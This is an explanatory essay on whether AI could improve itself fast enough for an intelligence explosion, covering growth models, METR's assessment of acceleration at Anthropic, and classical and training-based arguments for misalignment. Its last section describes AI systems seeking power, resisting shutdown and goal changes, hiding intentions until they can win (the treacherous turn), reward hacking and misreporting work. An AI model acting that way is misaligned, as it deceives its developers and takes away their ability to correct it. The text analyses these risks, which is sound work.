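Waiting for experiments is one example of a more general delay. The equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he proved that it determines whether singular growth is possible.

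His theorem has two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many generations, and the improvements must add up to an infinite total. Both are necessary because a finite number of finite improvements can never reach infinity, so infinitely many generations must fit into a finite period. This can only happen if the generations get shorter and shorter.

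The turns also have to shorten quickly enough. If successive turns take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows past any limit, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years in total, so the speed is infinite at the end of year four.

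Now suppose that no turn can take less than three months, perhaps because a new generation of chips or models always needs that long.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

If each turn takes at least three months, growth becomes exponential instead of singular, but the AI's level can still double every turn, which is sixteenfold a year. Growth could be faster if each turn brought a larger improvement than the last. For example, an AI whose level rose from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536 would get there in a year. Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity at a finite date in such cases, but it allows extremely rapid progress.

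There seems very likely to be a minimum time that each loop of AI improvement takes. Some of the loops Ord lists take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Others take months, such as redesigning the main training run, and a few take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. For example, an AI can quickly rewrite the software that organises its own work, but if the model underneath stays the same, the gains will probably run out. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human labour, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

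Burtsev's model has a similar limit. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects. In AI research, it compares how much a better AI helps later research with how quickly that research gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. But even with unlimited research effort, the effect can multiply by at most that number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain would be at most 2.25 times as large after a year.

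Burtsev also shows that laboratories that are each below the threshold can be above it as a group if they learn enough from one another. Someone measuring the loop inside one company could therefore miss runaway growth across the industry. That growth would be the more dispersed kind of takeoff that Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

### Can measurements settle the question?

Ord warns that a short run of measurements can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. His two conditions depend on the whole course of the process, and a few months of data reveal only a small part of it. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), which never reaches infinity at a finite date, even though the early months look like the beginning of a runaway. An apparently slow loop could likewise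 speed up later. He thinks returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but not nearly enough to establish one.

Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it, so a claim of acceleration needs to specify the scale. Computer chess has improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

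Measurements are also noisy, and most estimates of the returns lie close to the threshold, where small errors matter most. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. This seems useful even without an exact threshold, because a company that cut its development cycle from six months to six weeks would give outsiders much less time to react.

### What if part of the research cannot speed up?

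A common objection to runaway growth is that the slowest part of research will hold back the rest. Suppose AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast but does not speed up the other 10%. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 0.9 days for the first part and 10 days for the second, making it only about nine times as fast overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project could not be more than ten times as fast.

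This arithmetic is a good reason not to expect progress to speed up a hundredfold just because AI writes code a hundred times as fast. It's less convincing as an argument that the loop must stop, because the slow part can shrink. If AI learned to do 99% of the work a hundred times as fast, the project would take about two days, a speed-up of about fiftyfold. The objection is strongest for work that AI can't take over however clever it becomes. The most important candidate is running experiments, which takes computing power.

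Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power and the rest on people, and they use these shares to measure how much each contributes to progress. In the simplest economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, a loop that multiplies AI labour but adds no computing power has a third of its former strength. This cuts all their central estimates to below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. If computing power is strictly necessary for continued progress, the case for an explosion is even weaker, because the loop eventually stalls however high the returns are.

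Davidson and Houlden use the same kind of model but make a much smaller deduction, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have far more computing power than they used to, but their biggest models have grown as well, so they can't run many more of these experiments than before. If so, past progress did not come from running many more of them, and a fixed supply of computing power would slow progress less than the spending figures suggest. They add that improvements made after the main training run depend less on large experiments.

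They also cite the AI 2027 team's interviews with AI researchers, who guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumption, it would slow progress by nearly 80%. The researchers' answer implies that computing power contributes a little over a fifth, not two thirds, which would reduce the returns by about as much as Davidson and Houlden do. But the researchers were guessing about their own work, and a whole company might find it much harder than one person to work around such a cut.

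The disagreement is about how well extra thinking (labour) can make up for missing computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as each becomes a better replacement for the other. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same.

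| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None |
| 0.5 | About 2 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | About 50 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Tadepalli, their results range from labour and computing power being needed in fixed proportions to the two being good substitutes. That range allows almost anything from no gain to a very large one, so the results neither confirm nor refute the objection about computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they produce.

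The supply of computing power can grow. Cunningham and colleagues include a slower loop in which better AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more chips. This could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as companies could build the chips and data centres, so a takeoff within a few months would have to rely mainly on software.

### Cheaper AI or more capable AI?

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper deals with the other possible bottleneck, the research that still needs people. It replaces the single quantity A with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Standard models merge the two. This implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development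 of OpenAI's first GPT models.

A software intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI gets extremely good at some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more and more tasks, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. The number of artificial researchers then stays fixed, and in Jones's model a fixed number isn't enough to keep progress growing exponentially.

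In Tadepalli's equations, the tenfold limit in the 90% example applies if every task is needed in fixed proportion. People can then concentrate on the 10% of tasks that AI can't do, and research can grow at most tenfold. If researchers can partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, the limit is higher. It is about 370-fold with Tadepalli's main assumption, an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. Actual growth would be lower, because reaching the limit would take unlimited efficiency.

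Runaway growth requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has been growing about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the evaluation organisation METR, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

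That calculation depends on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Choosing which experiment to run may take a good scientist ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If the work left to people consists of such judgements, its share of the total could shrink much more slowly than 60% per doubling.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs:

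| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% describes the chosen inputs, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Those inputs come from different periods and don't match well. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. How fast efficiency improves also matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

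This is also the input on which existing estimates disagree most. One estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another, from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is only about 9% a year. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular inventions, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That gain combined a 2,700-fold improvement from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training with an improvement of only about 2.6-fold that was independent of scale, which works out to about 9% a year. If the 9% figure were right, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, too low for an explosion on fixed hardware. But that figure is for the cost of training, and the relevant cost in Tadepalli's model is that of running AI researchers.

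Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its results do not answer Ho and Whitfill's objection. A fixed supply of computing power could prevent an explosion even in simulations where both returns are above 1. In the model, AI also never automates research completely, and research judgement better than any human's only improves efficiency. Changing either assumption could make an explosion more likely. In their separate calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop's strength is currently below the threshold.

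### A large speed-up without a runaway

Progress could become dangerously fast even if growth never ran away. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. The growth curve would keep its shape, but every year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Companies and governments would have about five weeks to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken a year.

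Davidson and Houlden estimated how large such a speed-up would be. They imagined an AI system that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. In their model, with computing power for experiments fixed, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. Other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, mostly gave estimates between 5-fold and 28-fold. They settled on a cautious median estimate of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

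This initial jump can matter more than whether returns are above or below 1. Suppose that AI software normally doubles in efficiency every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that the jump is eightfold. If returns are 0.7, each doubling takes about 9% longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start. But if software is still far from its limits, their formula gives about 15 doublings in the first year instead of the usual four.

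Davidson and Houlden's full simulations also include a limit on how much software can improve, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind AI 2027, so by this standard that scenario is aggressive but not absurd. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

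The estimates also assume that AI has already replaced every researcher and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. If some essential work still needed people, the initial jump would be smaller. The model leaves out human decisions, such as a company choosing to slow down.

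## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR estimates that in October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. AI's help with the research probably explains most of the increase. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. People still direct the research, so Anthropic has not reached the stage that Davidson and Houlden modelled, in which AI has replaced every researcher. The doubled pace also doesn't mean that the loop of AI improving AI could keep accelerating by itself. The only published calculation of this, from September 2026, suggests that it could not yet, but it uses weak data.

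### What the trend lines measure

People who call AI progress exponential are often thinking of METR's time horizons, which Tadepalli used to measure capability. METR wanted a single scale for early models that could barely finish a coherent paragraph and later ones that write complex programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and measured how long human experts took to do them. One set has 66 tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another has problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

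At first the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the newer doubling time at 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. Tadepalli's 131-day figure falls between these, at about sevenfold a year. All three rates are exponential, but the horizons they project differ greatly within a few years.

Time horizons are usually given for tasks that a model completes half the time, and they are much shorter at stricter success rates. METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model could therefore complete some tasks that take several hours and still be unreliable on hour-long ones.

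Time horizons also become harder to measure as models improve. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in a test, it fails too few to show where its limit lies. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The tasks also all involve coding, which AI companies have worked especially hard on.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. Its scale is roughly logarithmic. Across existing models, ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points, so a steady rise in the score reflects exponential growth in inputs such as compute.

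Both measures have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Epoch index began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Human researchers can therefore cause an acceleration by inventing something, without help from the loop, and we can't tell from a steeper trend line which of the two is responsible.

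Neither measure covers control or power. A model that would sabotage its developers if it could gets the same score as one that never would, provided they complete the same tasks. The scores also leave out what a system can get access to outside the test, such as money, machines or people willing to help it. The scores are evidence for the first step of the takeover argument and some evidence for the second.

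### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch index to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens if three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

returns to research × research gain per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

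Cunningham and colleagues take the first number, the returns to research, to be 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. Doubling research effort therefore eventually doubles efficiency. The third number is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Nobody has measured the second number, which is how much one more index point raises the productivity of AI research. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product of the three to reach 1. They conclude that the loop sustains itself if one more index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

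At the threshold, each point raises research productivity by about 15%. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, their next model gains 4.5 points, and research effort roughly doubles. That is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time, even though ideas get harder to find. With a larger gain per point, each doubling would come sooner than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with real experience using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers assumed no benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by just under 50%, so the loop would have a little over half the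 strength needed to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. The figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points lead up to a different model, Opus 4.8. The 9% gain per point is also an average. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold over the first eight points and the rest of the way to fourfold over the last eight, the gain would have been about 5% a point at first and 13% recently. They think the gain has been rising like this, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

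The threshold is no more certain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. The table keeps their other inputs the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
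| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point would be more than enough, and the conclusion would reverse. Some of these estimates cover only the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year because companies use so much AI labour. That would lower the returns and raise the threshold. Outsiders can't calculate this properly because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

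### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had much better data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw test results for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

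METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests are included:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
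| Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Outsiders who study only released models could therefore miss much of the recent acceleration. The figure is lower when other companies' models are included, which is a reason not to treat Anthropic as typical. Its rivals may have sped up less, or Anthropic may partly have been catching up with them.

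METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would run at about 1.2 times the earlier pace instead of 2 times. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

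Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious if acceleration is dangerous, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80% figure. METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence. METR takes no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

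The twofold figure may also be too high even if METR read the data correctly. The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can grade, and progress may be faster on these than on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR's staff did not strongly expect to find acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the result surprised them, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

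Anthropic had been more cautious a few months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report. It wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). This is compatible with METR's estimate, since a pace of 2 with AI and 1.2 without it is a speed-up of about 1.7. But METR, which had also seen a private version of the report, judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

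The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a document for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

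### Why the companies' own numbers are larger

Numbers from inside the AI companies are often much larger than a factor of two. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than what the code achieves.

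If half of an engineer's day used to go on other work, such as deciding what to build, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. An eightfold increase in code means that engineers also do the other work faster, that they write more code for each decision, or both. They may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of limit on the gains from faster coding to estimate how much Anthropic's research could have sped up, though some of his colleagues disagree with him.

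Anthropic's employees gave an even higher figure in informal Slack polls. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort, and making individuals faster does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were imprecise, and people find it hard to judge such effects. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

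In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the systems well worth the computing power they use. But the figure measures an input to research rather than its output, and a very small share can grow 100-fold quickly.

AI models do well on some tests of research skill and poorly on others. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the Claude models of 2025. This matters because deciding what to try next is the part of research that people most often expect to remain human. In other tests, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Dhruv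 Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts in 2026 to have AI do research by itself, and found weaknesses in both choosing and executing ideas.

These results fit how Anthropic's staff describe their work. AI is most useful when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of AI research is like this, and the rest depends more on people.

### How much faster are the researchers?

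The gap between a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company is smaller than it seems. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much research labour would have to increase to produce METR's result.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through both better software and more hardware, and AI's help has sped up only the software. If each used to provide half of the progress, doubling the total pace means raising software's contribution from half of the old total to one and a half times the old total, so software has to improve three times as fast. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

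Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important in the Cobb-Douglas model, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, and has to keep increasing its research labour to maintain the new pace.

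Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold figure from the polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Her figure depends on her choice of model. The necessary increase is larger than 10 if experiments matter more than labour, and smaller if researchers can easily manage with fewer experiments. Her calculation does show that AI could be transforming researchers' daily work while the company's progress only doubles, so people could correctly call the change enormous if they look at the daily work, or moderate if they look at the index.

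### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff and computing power. METR compared one period with another while Anthropic's supply of both was growing. That growth can double the pace when it is amplified by a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

For example, suppose that growth in staff and hardware alone would add 10 points a year to a company's index, and that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement half as large. The 10 points lead to another 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. The company's pace stays at double what it would be without this feedback loop, but the loop is only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. If staff and hardware stopped growing, progress would slow down.

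The September calibration put the loop at a little over half the necessary strength. By the same arithmetic, a loop of that strength would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR's estimate is roughly what the model of Cunningham and colleagues predicts, so it is consistent with their verdict. It can't confirm the verdict, because the arithmetic assumes that the pace has settled. A stronger loop might also have doubled the average pace in its first year before making progress much faster still, and Ord warns that researchers can't distinguish these cases from a short run of data.

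In about six weeks, published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times, in Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5.5, to 1.7 and then 1.9. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the rise partly reflects the data available to the researchers, rather than a growing speed-up.

Other METR findings make the September verdict less certain. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, and it found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The September calculation also used older models and a fourfold productivity gain, while staff now report a twelvefold gain.

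The same calculation applies to the polls, in which reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. At 15% a point, a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 index points. The polls therefore imply that the loop has crossed the threshold if the newest model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, but not if it is further ahead. If labour makes up only half of research, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling it raises research output by only about 40%, so the cutoff falls to just over two points. This would be a useful test if the polls were reliable, but METR is right to give them little weight.

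The gains could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, which could cause "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts hold back progress. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. AI currently helps most with easily checked tasks, such as speeding up a program, so part of the present acceleration may be a spurt.

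METR's investigation therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration in the near future more plausible, but does not show that it has begun. The investigation led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra says that a simple extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but the evidence does not show whether it does.

Companies could provide much of the missing evidence without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. A randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed would be the most direct test, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress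 they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

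## Why would a capable system act against its developers?

The fourth step of the takeover argument depends on misalignment, and there are two main arguments for expecting it. The older one is about what any rational agent would do, whatever its goals, and philosophers have recently found large gaps in it. The other is about what companies' training methods actually teach. It needs fewer assumptions, and tests in 2025 and 2026 support part of it. In those tests, models broke rules and misreported their work while trying to complete tasks, but none showed a model following a long-term plan to take power.

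### The classical argument

Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the older argument between 2008 and 2014. Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. A superintelligent system's only final goal could be to make paperclips, and its intelligence would make it better at producing them without giving it other final goals.

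Bostrom's second idea, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A paperclip-maker will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, and more if it has more metal. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has similar reasons to stay switched on and to collect computers. People might be a threat to either system, or a source of useful material.

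The third idea is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If a system understands that its developers will retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its goals are. It would act on those goals only once its developers could no longer stop it.

The full argument can be set out as five premises, drawing partly on Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*:

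1. A very intelligent system can have almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives a system a reason to seek power, including resources and protection from being switched off.
3. Developers cannot be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed this tendency.
4. A system that understands its position will hide the tendency until it can win.
5. A superhuman system that sought power would probably get it, at humanity's expense.

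The conclusion is that releasing such a system could be catastrophic even if it had behaved well in every test. Tarsney defends only part of the second premise and thinks it unclear whether the third will prove true. The fifth premise depends on the assumption that great ability would bring great power, which many critics dispute.

The fourth premise makes the argument hard to test, because good behaviour could come from a safe system or from one waiting until it can take power. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the Sable story, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could refute. But researchers can look for a consequence of the treacherous turn. A system that wanted power and overestimated its chances would act too early and get caught, so weaker models should sometimes reveal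 that they want power.

### The argument from training

Developers can't write an aim directly into a modern AI model. They reward it for certain behaviour, and training makes that behaviour more common. This leaves two ways for the model to end up with the wrong aim.

The first reason is that the reward may not match what the developers want. Exploiting the difference is called reward hacking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an example from 2017 in which researchers wanted a simulated agent to water tomatoes. They rewarded it for having as few dry tomatoes as possible in view. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering them. This was an easier way to earn the reward, and it required no hostility towards anyone.

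The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward may be correct but the system learns to pursue something that is merely correlated with it. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

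Collecting too many keys is far less serious than taking over the world, so the argument from training also needs the second premise of the classical argument to explain why a system might attempt a takeover. A system that cares about its score, for example, might want to control whatever produces the score and to prevent anyone from correcting it. The argument from training is still the better of the two, because it gives a reason to expect particular unintended aims instead of treating every possible aim as equally likely.

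Some evidence that critics use against the classical argument fits the argument from training quite well. Language models tend to flatter their users, and El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, interprets this as too much deference to people, the opposite of cold power-seeking. Flattery isn't a bid for power, but it is what we would expect if training rewarded models for answers that people liked, even though the developers wanted true ones.

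### Does almost any goal favour power?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources first.

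Gallow then considers a rational system whose desires are chosen at random. If the system has two options with different expected results, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one option is to survive and the other is to be destroyed.

With more options or several decisions in a row, he does find three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** A system may love or hate an outcome that it can bring about for certain. An option that could lead to many outcomes averages them out, so it is less often the best choice.
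- **More choices later.** Suppose a system can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait four times out of five.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose a system can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose a third if it changes them. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the three, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

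The third bias supports one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The other two biases give Bostrom's conclusion little support. A preference for more choices can lead a system to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a system that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most possible plans begin with playing, so a system with random desires will probably play. Killing everyone might also leave a system with fewer choices, because other people create many of the decisions an agent faces.

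Tarsney gives the best answer to Gallow. He agrees that we often can't say which option gives a system more power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether control of a bank or of a laboratory is more useful to it depends on its goals. But absolute power is useful to a system whatever its goals, because it can then bring about the outcome it likes best.

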